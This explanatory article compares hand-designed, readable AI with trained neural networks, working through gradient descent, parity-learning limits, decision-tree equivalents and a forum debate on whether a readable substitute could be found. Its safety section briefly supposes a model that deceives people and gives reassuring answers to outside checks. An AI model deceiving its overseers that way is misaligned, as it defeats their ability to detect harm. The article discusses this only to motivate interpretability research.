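# Could hand-designed, readable AI replace deep learning, and how much slower would it be to build?

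## The proposal, and what "slower" means

There are two broad ways to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as one that recognises cats or plays chess. A designer can write a program that spells out what to look for and what to do about it. Alternatively, the designer can set up a neural network, which is a large number of simple connected units, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are right. Rule-writing dominated the field's first decades. Deep learning, which means training networks whose units form many layers, produced today's chatbots and image generators.

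A trained network can work very well even if nobody understands how it works. Some AI safety researchers would therefore like to replace it with a program that people can read, and they accept that this would take longer to build. People disagree about how much longer. One view is that the delay would be manageable with enough money and patience. Another is that nobody would ever find such a program, or that it would be as unreadable as the network once it was large enough to be useful.

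### One cat recogniser, built twice

Suppose the task is to decide whether a greyscale picture, 100 pixels by 100, shows a cat. The computer stores the picture as a list of 10,000 brightness values.

Someone who builds the recogniser by hand starts by choosing features, which are properties of the input that the system detects and uses. In this case they might be pointed ears, whiskers and slit pupils. Together the features make up the system's representation, the terms in which it describes a picture. The designer writes code to detect each feature and then a rule to combine them, such as "answer 'cat' if at least two of the three are present". The rule takes a minute to write, but the detectors are hard because the designer has to define "pointed ear" in terms of brightness values, in a way that holds at any angle and in any light. A hand-built chess program works the same way. Its features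 are things like an exposed king or an extra rook, and its evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further, adds them up.

Someone who trains a network chooses no features. If each of the 10,000 pixels feeds 100 units, the first layer alone has a million connections, and each connection has a weight, an adjustable number. The weights start random, as the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn explains in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). Given a picture of a cat, the network might output 0.3, where 1 would mean "certainly a cat". The loss measures how wrong this output is; one common loss is the squared error, here (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Gradient descent changes every weight a little, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this over many pictures. Backpropagation computes that direction for all the weights in one backward pass through the network.

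A trained network has features that nobody wrote. In image models, according to *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, detectors for lines lead to detectors for curves, then eyes, then faces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of a car detector that responds when wheel detectors are active in the lower part of the image. Most units, though, respond to a mix of unrelated things, because networks represent more concepts than they have units. Anthropic's researchers used a further technique to separate these concepts and found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion.

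Suppose the recogniser fails on a sleeping Scottish Fold, a cat with flat ears and, in this picture, shut eyes. The designer of the hand-built program can open the ear detector, see why it returned "no", and work out how a change would affect other pictures. With the network, the designer would usually add pictures of sleeping Scottish Folds and train it further. That may well work, but it shifts a million numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that now respond to a folded ear or say what else the training changed. A system is interpretable, or readable, when a person can say what each part does and predict what changing it would do.

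### Why anyone wants a substitute

The main motive is safety. Amodei traces many of the worries about AI to the fact that nobody can follow what happens inside a model. Without that understanding, its makers can't rule out in advance that it will deceive people or cause harm they never intended. Watching the model from outside is a poor check on deception, since a deceptive model would also give reassuring answers. There are legal reasons too. Lenders must explain some mortgage decisions, which keeps unreadable models out of that business. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model after it has been trained, by working backwards from its weights.

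Johannes Mayer asked on a web forum why almost nobody was trying to avoid the problem from the start. Mayer had spoken to between 20 and 40 people in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and none had raised the idea of a general AI that is transparent by construction. Mayer's example of transparent code was QuickSort, a standard sorting procedure only a few lines long. Anyone who reads the code can see that the output list is as long as the input list, and that no item has been lost or duplicated. A general AI would be enormously longer, but Mayer hoped a designer could still build it from components, and those from smaller components, each short enough to understand. People would then understand the system from its design and wouldn't have to work out how it functions after it was built.

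Segerie and Gédéon's *Constructability* (2024) proposes an engineering plan with a similar aim. Language models would write the AI as plain code, proposing small changes that reviewers inspect before accepting. When the system fails at something, someone would add or correct a named piece of code instead of adjusting all the weights through training, and the project's history would record who changed what and why. A reviewer could also look for the part of the program that sets its aims. Segerie and Gédéon call their case armchair reasoning and expect that early versions would need some small neural networks.

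### Good old-fashioned AI and its neighbours

The philosopher John Haugeland named the rule-writing tradition "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. According to Haugeland and Pagondiotis's 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, researchers in this tradition thought intelligence consisted of extensive factual knowledge about the world and a flexible ability to reason with it. They expected machines to supply both, because computers can store symbols and apply explicit rules to them. This approach led the field for about 25 years. Haugeland called it "old-fashioned" because by the mid-1980s younger scientists were leaving it for "connectionist" systems, an older name for neural networks.

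In such a system, "cat" is a symbol with properties that a person has given it. Mayer and Thomas Kehrenberg point out that reasoning over such symbols, such as inferring that an animal is orange because it is a tiger, is easier than getting to the right symbols from a photograph, or even from the blocky world of the video game Minecraft. A designer who builds that second step by hand has to supply a lot of detail.

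John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected to Haugeland's account in a draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He argued that the field never depended on the theory that human thinking is computation, only on the claim that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour. A readable program could recognise cats in a way no brain does, so the present proposal also needs only the second claim. People now use "GOFAI" more loosely than Haugeland did, for any AI whose knowledge and rules a designer writes explicitly, even one that only plays chess.

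It is easy to confuse hand-written rules with readable models that a machine has learned. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which McCarthy's review discusses, is a good small example. It scored a position with a sum of this form:

score = w₁ × (kings) + w₂ × (single men) + w₃ × (control of the centre) + …

Samuel took the features from books about checkers. The program found the weights by replaying master games and adjusting the numbers until the formula favoured the moves that experts considered good. The formula is readable because every weight belongs to a named feature, but it can use only the features on the list. For example, a single king can pin two enemy men against the edge of the board, an advantage that may not show for 30 moves. No setting of the weights captured this properly, so somebody would have had to alter the program.

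Modern attempts to learn readable models usually add a pressure towards simplicity during training. One way is to add a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the weights, so that most of them shrink to zero and fewer connections remain to understand. Another is to search over short symbolic programs instead of weights. A contributor to the forum discussion *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology* says that gentle pressure hardly makes the model more readable, while strong pressure removes the flexibility that made deep learning work.

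Hybrids combine symbolic programs with neural networks. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, from November 2025, describes a system by the researcher Jiayuan Mao in which a network picks out the objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A hybrid cat recogniser would apply a hand-written rule to the output of trained ear and whisker detectors. Segerie and Gédéon built something similar for flowers, training tiny networks to recognise petals, leaves and other parts and joining them according to a written plan. Their system was 76% accurate at telling one kind of flower from other images, against 92% for an ordinary network of about 1,000 weights. They could also swap one petal detector for another without a noticeable loss. A hybrid meets Mayer's request only in part,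 because the plan that joins the networks is readable but the networks themselves are still trained weights.

### Four measures of speed

"Slower" can refer to calendar time, human labour, computation or data, and a method can lose on one of these while winning on another.

Calendar time is the time from the start of a project to a working system. Labour is the number of hours people work on it. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 100 person-years. That is four years for a team of 25 if the work divides cleanly, which it often doesn't. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOPs. A training run on 1,000 chips for ten days uses as much computation as one on 10,000 chips for a day. People writing rules by hand use almost none. A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and revises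 code on its own, replaces much of the labour of design with computation.

Data is the experience a method uses, such as labelled pictures, finished games, or single actions in a simulator. The more explicit method can need less of it. Mao told Scientific American that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on the questions about objects, and that the hybrid needed a tenth as many. With 1% of the examples (7,000), the hybrid still reached 92%.

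A comparison of speed means little unless it specifies both the measure and the standard of performance, as an older experiment that Segerie and Gédéon recount shows. Researchers tried two ways of getting a simulated robot to do a backflip. In one, a person gave around 900 judgements of the robot's attempts, and the system learned from these what a good flip looks like. In the other, the researchers spent two hours writing a formula to score the movement. The 900 judgements would take two and a half hours at ten seconds each, or 45 minutes at three seconds each, so either method could be the slower one. The hand-written formula also produced a less elegant flip, so the two times are not for quite the same result.

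### What "astronomically slower" means

People who doubt that anyone could find a readable substitute often say that the search would be astronomically slower than training. Taken strictly, the phrase describes how the time needed grows with the size of the problem. Growth is exponential when each fixed increase in size multiplies the time by the same factor. This is very different from one method taking, say, 1,000 times as long as another at every size.

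Suppose a recogniser needs several parts, each with ten candidate versions, only one of which works, and each test takes one second. A designer who can test each part alone needs at most ten tests per part, but one who learns nothing until every part is right may have to try every combination.

| Number of parts | Testing each part alone | The same, 1,000 times slower | Testing only whole combinations |
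|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 14 hours | 28 hours |
| 10 | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 317 years |
| 20 | 200 seconds | 2.3 days | 3 trillion years |

With three parts, the exponential method is faster than the one with the thousandfold handicap, but with 20 it needs more than 200 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would cut the handicapped method's 2.3 days to a fifth of a second, but it would let the exponential method handle only six more parts in the same time. Hiring more people or running more coding agents has the same limited effect.

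So if hand design takes a fixed multiple of the labour deep learning takes, whether it is feasible depends on the budget, which could be very large. A thousand times the labour that went into Watson is 100,000 person-years, or the full careers of 2,500 people. If the labour grows exponentially with the size of the problem, no budget is big enough for any but small problems.

Which case applies depends on whether a method gets useful guidance from a design that is partly right, not on how many designs are possible. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to Scientific American, because each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white. Programs still play it well because they look only at the promising moves. An ear detector gives plenty of guidance, because a designer can test it on pictures of ears before the whisker detector exists.

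Knowledge about the world may be harder to program by hand. Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss "The box was in the pen", a sentence that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used in 1960 to show the difficulty of machine translation. A translator has to realise that the pen is a child's playpen, because a typical box won't fit inside a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of all three objects, but it would still have to identify size as the relevant fact, and to do so it might have to consider facts in combination. Thirty stored facts allow about a billion combinations. If the preceding sentence mentions missing microfilm, the box may be tiny and the pen could be a fountain pen.

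## How gradient descent finds features, and what each step costs

A network with six weights is enough to show a whole step of gradient descent in actual numbers.

### One training step by hand

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness 1 and 0.5, and the right answer is 1, for "cat". Two hidden units, A and B, sit between the pixels and the output. ("Hidden" just means that they are neither input nor output.) Each unit multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The output is a weighted sum of A and B. With the starting weights in the table below, the forward pass gives:

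A = 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

B = 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4

output = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3

The loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, as in the cat recogniser described earlier.

The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is 2 × (0.3 − 1) = −1.4, so a small rise in the output lowers the loss by 1.4 times as much. The weight from A to the output multiplies a value of 0.5, so its slope is −1.4 × 0.5 = −0.70. A reaches the output through a weight of 0.2, so the slope for A is −1.4 × 0.2 = −0.28. For B it is −1.4 × 0.5 = −0.70. Multiplying the slopes for A and B by the pixel values gives the slopes for the other four weights. The update then subtracts a tenth of each slope from its weight. The designer chooses this fraction, called the learning rate.

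| Weight | Start | Slope of the loss | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 to A | 0.40 | −0.28 | 0.428 |
| Pixel 2 to A | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0.214 |
| Pixel 1 to B | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.170 |
| Pixel 2 to B | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.635 |
| A to output | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.270 |
| B to output | 0.50 | −0.56 | 0.556 |

With the new weights the network outputs 0.42 for the same picture, and the loss falls to 0.34. Real training averages the slopes over a batch of pictures before each update.

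### The price of a gradient

A more obvious way to find a slope is to change the weight slightly and run the network again. Raising the weight between A and the output from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the loss from 0.49 to about 0.483, which gives a slope of −0.6975, close to the exact −0.70. Finding every slope this way takes one run for the starting point and one more for each weight, so seven runs here and n + 1 for a network with n weights.

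Backpropagation avoids the extra runs because the slopes for different weights share most of their calculation. For example, all six slopes above used the same −1.4. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, state the general result that if a program computes a number in T elementary operations, another program can compute that number and its entire gradient in at most C × T operations. C depends on the kinds of operation the program uses, not on the number of weights. The backward pass visits each operation once and does a small, fixed amount of work there.

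For example, multiplying 1,000 numbers together takes 999 multiplications. The product's slope with respect to any one number is the product of the other 999, so computing each slope separately would take almost a million multiplications. The backward pass computes all 1,000 slopes with about 2,000 multiplications.

Researchers arrived at this result, called the cheap gradient principle, more than once. Gasnikov and colleagues credit 1984 work by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky, while *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces it to an observation by Phil Wolfe that Griewank later took up. Baur and Strassen had proved a version in 1983 with C = 3, but they counted only multiplications and divisions between two non-constant quantities. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues report in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015) that C is below 6 and typically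 2 or 3 when all operations are counted. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 4 or 5 in many cases. Baydin and colleagues also timed both methods on a formula from thermodynamics. With 8 variables, nudging them one at a time took 6.9 times as long as evaluating the formula once, and the backward method took 2.2 times as long. With 50 variables, the figures were 28.6 and 2.0.

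If one evaluation of a network with a billion weights takes a second, backpropagation computes the gradient for one step in about three seconds. Testing the weights one at a time takes a billion seconds, or 32 years. Over 100,000 steps, backpropagation takes three and a half days, and testing each weight takes 3.2 million years. The slowdown grows linearly with the number of weights, not exponentially, but a factor of 300 million still makes the method impractical.

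The backward pass saves computation but uses extra memory. It needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, such as A = 0.5 above, so the computer has to store them or calculate them again. Gasnikov and colleagues call this memory use the bottleneck in training large networks.

Gradient descent also needs a program whose steps have useful slopes, and hand-written rules often have none. Consider the rule "answer 'cat' if at least two of the three features are present". A slight change to one detector's threshold leaves nearly every answer unchanged, so the slope for those answers is zero. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tried to train through a function shaped like a staircase with 55 steps, whose slope is also zero almost everywhere. A smoothed version of the staircase trained slowly and sometimes failed completely. A different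 local update rule, which did not rely on the staircase's slope, solved the problem efficiently. So a designer improving explicit rules can't rely on having an easily computed gradient, and usually has to work from test results or find a substitute for the gradient.

### Searching without gradients

Testing weights one at a time is the crudest way to search without gradients. Evolution strategies make many copies of the network, change all the weights in each copy by random amounts, score the copies, and move the original weights towards the changes that scored well.

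In theory this doesn't remove the handicap. For well-behaved functions, a method that tries one random direction per step needs about n times as many steps as one that uses the true gradient, according to *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026). *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) notes that some dependence on n is unavoidable without further assumptions. It also cites results that replace n with a quantity related to the total curvature of the loss, which can be much smaller than n if the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

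Results in practice have been better than the worst case. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 altered copies per step. On a task that required combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a target, one model with 3 billion weights went from 10% to 60.5% correct, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Reinforcement learning also has to learn from a score for the whole answer, so the experiment did not compare evolution strategies with an exact gradient. The models had also already had ordinary training, so most of the useful features were presumably in place.

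Starting from random weights takes far more copies. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model this way with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per update, and found that large numbers of copies were necessary. Their model reached 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), against 3.58 for a network trained with backpropagation. This shows that random search can train a working language model from random weights, given about a million trials per update. It doesn't show which training method is better, because the two networks had different designs and number formats.

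### How features form

In the six-weight network, B's pixel weights moved two and a half times as far as A's because B had the larger weight to the output. Each picture in the training set pushes each weight in this way. If a pattern of pixels has nothing to do with cats, some pictures push the weights up and others push them down, and the pushes mostly cancel. But if a unit happens to start out responding slightly more to pointed ears than to other things, the pushes tend to go in the same direction, and over many steps the unit becomes an ear detector without anyone having to define an ear. Units in the next layer can then build on its output.

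In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) study a toy problem where the pushes can be calculated exactly. Each input is a list of random bits, written as +1 or −1. The answer is a parity function of a hidden subset of the bits, meaning it is +1 if the subset contains an even number of −1s and −1 if it contains an odd number. If the subset has two bits, the answer is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ.

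Suppose there are five bits, the first two are the hidden pair, and a single unit starts with all five weights at 1. The unit passes on a signal when at least three of the bits are +1. The loss is the negative of the output times the right answer. One step of gradient descent, averaged over all 32 possible inputs, raises the weights of the two hidden bits by 0.1875 and lowers the other three by 0.0625. One unit can't compute parity, but after this step its two largest weights are those of the hidden bits.

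The push on a weight depends on how often the answer matches that weight's input bit while the unit is active. A bit in the pair matches the answer when the other bit in the pair is +1, which is likely when most of the bits are +1. A bit outside the pair matches when the product of that bit and the two in the pair is +1, and a majority of +1s affects that product less.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on problems with up to 30 bits and hidden subsets of up to four. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every problem in at least a fifth of the trials. In most cases, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then jumped. The evidence suggests that the jumps weren't luck. A random search would sometimes finish early, but they saw no early successes in a million trials of one problem. Measurements of the weights also showed steady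 progress while accuracy was still flat.

### Parity: where training is the slow method

The steady push gets weaker as the problem grows. With a hidden subset of k bits out of n, the difference between the pushes on relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n^((k−1)/2). For n = 100 and k = 10, that is about one part in a billion. Random error in the average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the difference would take something like 10¹⁸ examples.

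A designer who knows that the answer is a parity can use algebra instead. Each bit is 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the hidden subset contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Let s₁ be 1 if the first bit belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the other bits. Each example then gives an equation in these unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three bits and three examples: 110 gives 1, 011 gives 1, and 111 gives 0.

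s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the top and bottom equations leaves s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is the first and third bits. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations. It takes about m × n² operations for m equations in n unknowns, as *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough, so the total is about n³ operations.

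| Method | Rough cost | Steps for n = 100, k = 10 | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | n³ | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| Trying every subset of k bits | number of subsets | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 4.8 hours |
| Gradient methods | nᵏ | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |

In the last row, the formula nᵏ leaves out constants that depend on k and can be large. Dividing 10²⁰ by the number of ways to order ten items, 3.6 million, brings it close to the number of subsets. Even with that lower figure, elimination takes about 17 million times less computation.

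Gradient descent learns a parity slowly because a gradient is an average over examples, and averages carry very little information about a parity. A guess that gets nine of the ten hidden bits right matches the answer exactly half the time, as does a guess that gets all ten wrong. Parity is therefore a real case of the slowest search in the earlier table, the one that tests only whole combinations.

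Theorists make this precise with the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees single examples, only averages that are each accurate to within some tolerance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a query with tolerance τ can test only about 1/τ² candidate parities. At a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 candidates per query, out of 17 trillion in the example above. Barak and colleagues conclude that such a learner can't do much better than trying all the subsets.

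If the hidden subset can have any size, there are 2ⁿ candidates, and the computation gradient descent needs grows exponentially with n. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on this version, by around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training, although they were large enough to represent the answer. Gaussian elimination would need about 27,000 operations for 30 bits. A bigger network wouldn't have helped, because the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset shrinks exponentially with n, whatever the network's design.

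### How far the limits reach

The shortcut depends on clean data. Elimination adds equations together, so one wrong answer can spoil the whole solution. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong. A set of 100 examples then has a 0.6% chance of containing no errors. A solver could keep drawing new sets and checking the results, and would need about 170 attempts, which is still quick. With 1,000 bits, a set needs 1,000 examples, and the chance that it contains no errors is about 5 in 10²³, so the method is useless.

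Nobody knows a good replacement. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* (2025) reports that no known algorithm learns a noisy parity on k bits substantially faster than n to a power proportional to k. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that when the subset can be any size, the problem is hard even if only about one answer in √n is wrong. Several encryption schemes rely on such problems being hard. Gradient descent tolerates noise quite well. Barak and colleagues found that their results held when they flipped a constant fraction of the answers. The designer therefore loses most of the known advantage over gradient descent on large, noisy parity problems.

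Gradient descent itself can also get round the bound. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using one example at a time, can efficiently learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. This is possible because a gradient from a single example can carry that example's exact bits into the weights. The result fails for noisy gradients averaged over large batches. The proof also relies on a specially built starting network, which makes training imitate the other algorithm step by step. Someone has to design that network, and for parity that amounts to building elimination into it by hand.

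Bounds based on statistical queries describe real training only loosely, because they assume errors that an adversary could choose, while the errors in SGD come from the random choice of examples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) make this point in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* and analyse ordinary SGD directly. They prove that it also faces the predicted difficulty on certain wave-like functions that extend parity to continuous inputs. Training a two-layer network on these functions takes more examples than any fixed power of the number of inputs.

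*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines where training gets stuck, using a simplified relative of neural networks that can represent parity exactly. Under a condition on the size of the weights, this model has no false bottoms, which are settings where every small change increases the loss even though a better setting exists elsewhere. But around a half-learned parity, the loss becomes exponentially flatter as the number of inputs grows, so the downhill slope is too slight to follow in any reasonable time.

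*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) finds a related lower limit on network size. For the class of learners it considers, if the effective width at the start of training is below a certain threshold, the gradients are zero whichever subset is hidden, so the learner cannot identify the subset however long it trains.

### What the designer has to know

Knowing some of the bits in a parity greatly shrinks the search for the rest. If a parity depends on ten of 100 bits, there are 17 trillion possible subsets. A designer who knows five of the ten has 58 million left to try, and one who knows nine has 91. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses the same effect in training. Revealing one bit of a three-bit parity turns it into a two-bit parity. A network can learn the two-bit version from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length,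 while the three-bit version needs roughly the square of that.

Knowing the intermediate steps can matter just as much. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each containing one sloping line. The task was to determine whether the number of downward slopes was even or odd. When they trained the network on the final answer alone, it succeeded with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the direction of each line during training, it reached a good solution with up to four images within 2,500 steps. The successful system was still a trained network, and the designer had contributed one fact, that the slope of each line mattered.

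They also compared three ways of training a network to find the bends in a graph made of straight pieces. A general layer needed at least on the order of n³·⁵ training steps for a graph with n points, or about 10 million for 100 points, ignoring constant factors. A layer that applied the same small filter everywhere needed about n³, or a million. Also rescaling the inputs to that filter made the number of steps independent of n. The right filter is three numbers, 1, −2 and 1, which anyone who knows a little calculus could write down without training anything. Applied to the heights 1, 2, 3, it gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, because the line is straight. Applied to 2, 3, 2, it gives 2 − 6 + 2 = −2, because there is a bend.

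The ratio between the two speeds therefore depends on the task as well as on gradient descent. For parity with clean data, the designer knows the exact form of the answer, and hand design is millions of times faster. For recognising cats, nobody has an equation to solve, and gradient descent does much better than it does on parity because even a rough ear detector lowers the loss a little. Furman and colleagues argue that practical tasks must have some property that parity lacks, or networks couldn't learn them as well as they do, but which property is still an open question. Barak and colleagues ask to what extent tasks such as language processing and writing programs contain parity-like subproblems. A designer who could recognise those subproblems might well beat training on them.

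## Whether a readable equivalent could be found without training

Unlike with parity, nobody can state in advance what form a solution to recognising cats or writing English would take. Trained networks can do both tasks, so their weights must contain some procedure that works. In April 2023, commenters on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argued about whether people could have written such a procedure without first training a network.

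1a3orn's post argued that substantially more readable alternatives probably don't exist, and that hoping for one distracts people from the hard work of understanding the networks they have. The post also listed successes of interpretability research. One commenter thought these two positions were in conflict, for the following reasons:

1. If interpretability research succeeds, researchers can restate what a network computes as a readable, high-level algorithm.
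2. They could run that algorithm as ordinary code, and it would behave as the network does.
3. So a readable program with the network's abilities exists.
4. So it makes sense to wish that people had designed such programs directly, and direct design is a promising line of research.

The objector's example was a group of units that detects curves in an image network. Once researchers know what function the group computes, they can replace the units with handwritten code that computes the same function. If they have understood the units correctly, the network behaves as before. Doing the same for every group would turn the whole network into code.

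1a3orn accepted the first three steps for the sake of argument but rejected the fourth. People may be able to convert a trained network into a readable program but still have no way of finding that program from scratch, "in the lifetime of the universe" or at all.

The first step is also open to doubt. Another commenter, who agreed with 1a3orn's main thesis, said the post made interpretability sound too easy, because real networks are full of overlapping and confused representations. If part of a network has no description much simpler than its weights, that part has no readable equivalent.

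### A network rewritten as a decision tree

1a3orn used the decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer, to illustrate the difference between an equivalent existing and someone being able to find it. Any network of ReLU units, the kind of hidden unit used in the six-weight network above, has an exact equivalent decision tree. This is because each ReLU unit is either off and contributes nothing, or on and contributes a weighted sum. For any given pattern of on and off units, the whole network therefore reduces to one simple formula.

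Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness p and q, each between 0 and 1, and the network has three hidden units:

A = p + q − 1 if that is positive, otherwise 0

B = p − q if that is positive, otherwise 0

C = 4p − 3 if that is positive, otherwise 0

output = A + B − C

A is on when p + q is above 1, B when p is above q, and C when p is above 0.75. The equivalent tree tests these conditions in turn, and every route through it ends in a formula:

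| p + q > 1? | p > q? | p > 0.75? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | p − q |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 − 3p − q |
| Yes | No | No | p + q − 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 − 3p + q |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2p − 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 − 2p |

For p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the network computes A = 0.2, B = 0.2 and C = 0, so the output is 0.4. In the tree, the answers are yes, yes and no, which lead to the formula 2p − 1, and this also gives 0.4. Three units have eight possible on-off patterns, but the one with only C on never occurs. A and B are both off only when p + q is at most 1 and p is at most q. In that case p is at most 0.5, so C must be off too.

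On a graph of p against q, the three conditions are straight lines that cut the square of possible pictures into seven regions, one for each row of the table. Inside each region the first layer's outputs are simple formulas, so each unit in a second layer would add another straight cut, but in a different place in each region. The tree would therefore need a new set of tests at the end of every route.

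For one hidden layer with m units and n inputs, the maximum number of regions is the number of ways to choose at most n of the m units. With three units and two inputs, the maximum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When there are at least as many inputs as units, the maximum is 2ᵐ.

| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 56 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 19 trillion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

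The bottom right entry is for the cat recogniser described earlier, which had 10,000 pixels feeding 100 units. A computer that wrote out a billion routes a second would need 40 trillion years to finish the tree. These figures are maximums. Real photographs probably fall into far fewer regions, but the tree would still be too large for anyone to read.

### Why tree-learning would not find it

The network can encode 10³⁰ formulas in about a million weights because the same 100 units contribute to all of them. When training improves one unit, it changes the output in every region where that unit is on. The routes through a tree share much less. Each ends in its own formula, which a tree-learning program has to work out from the training pictures that follow that route. A million pictures can follow at most a million routes, so the program would have no pictures for almost all of the 10³⁰ routes.

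Standard tree-learning programs also build from the top down. At each point they pick the test that best separates the cats from everything else, usually by comparing a single input with a threshold. A tree built from such tests can only approximate the slanted line p + q = 1 with a staircase of small steps. Parity is harder still, because no single bit separates the answers, so the program has no guidance on which bit to test first. A tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,024 routes to compute the parity of ten bits.

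So 1a3orn's general principle is sound, but it also applies to networks. Training didn't find the answer in the parity experiments, even though the networks could represent it. We can know that a solution exists in some form and still know little about how hard it is to find. That depends on the search method, and learning decision trees is only one method.

The objector argued instead that a tree is the wrong kind of translation. Interpretability researchers want to recover the algorithm that a network carries out, and a tree only gives the same outputs. In the three-unit network, for example, the definitions of A, B and C are shorter than the seven-row table and make it easier to see what would happen if someone changed C. This makes it more plausible that a readable equivalent of a large network could be reasonably compact. But it doesn't help with the fourth step of the argument, because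 researchers would still get the compact version by studying an already trained network.

### The claim that hand design is slower, but not astronomically slower

1a3orn doubted that anyone would want to predict success for a research programme that ignored neural networks and built their representations directly. A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* did predict success, mainly for a world in which people had abandoned neural networks or declared them off-limits. The commenter thought hand design would be slower than training because it takes more mastery of the subject, but "would not be astronomically slower".

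The commenter agreed that learning a decision tree from scratch would take absurdly long, even for a task as limited as evaluating chess positions. But people wrote chess evaluation functions by hand, and these worked reasonably well until networks replaced them. Tree-learning is therefore too crude a test of hand design in general, because people can succeed where tree-learning programs would fail.

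Hand-written chess functions mostly add up weighted terms for things like passed pawns, mobility and threats, as example code from the University of Vermont shows, so the commenter's description of them as essentially decision trees isn't quite right. The correction strengthens the argument, because a sum of 30 yes-or-no features needs only 30 weights, while a tree that gave the same scores could need a billion routes (2³⁰). Every term in the sum counts in every position where its feature is present. Hand-written evaluation functions are therefore compact in the same way networks are, and their designers have never had to work with trees.

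The commenter also said that hand design is slower "almost by definition". This is true when nobody yet understands the problem, because a designer has to understand it first and someone training a network does not. But it isn't true for problems that people already understand, such as clean parity problems.

"Not astronomically" is harder to assess, because the commenter gave no number. It has to mean that hand design takes some multiple of the labour of training, perhaps a large one, but that this labour doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Chess supports this only modestly. Its rules are fixed and fit on a page, every position is fully visible, and a programmer can test a new term by having the program play a few thousand games. A designer working on ordinary language has none of these advantages. The commenter's further claim, that the chess representations would have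 kept improving if networks hadn't arrived, is a guess.

Restricting the prediction to a world without networks answers the objection that networks outperformed hand design. Researchers tend to leave a method when a better one appears, and a method that nobody works on stops improving whether or not it has reached its limit. The lack of progress in hand design since networks overtook it is therefore weak evidence against the approach. However, the restriction also makes the prediction impossible to test directly, because nobody can rerun history without networks.

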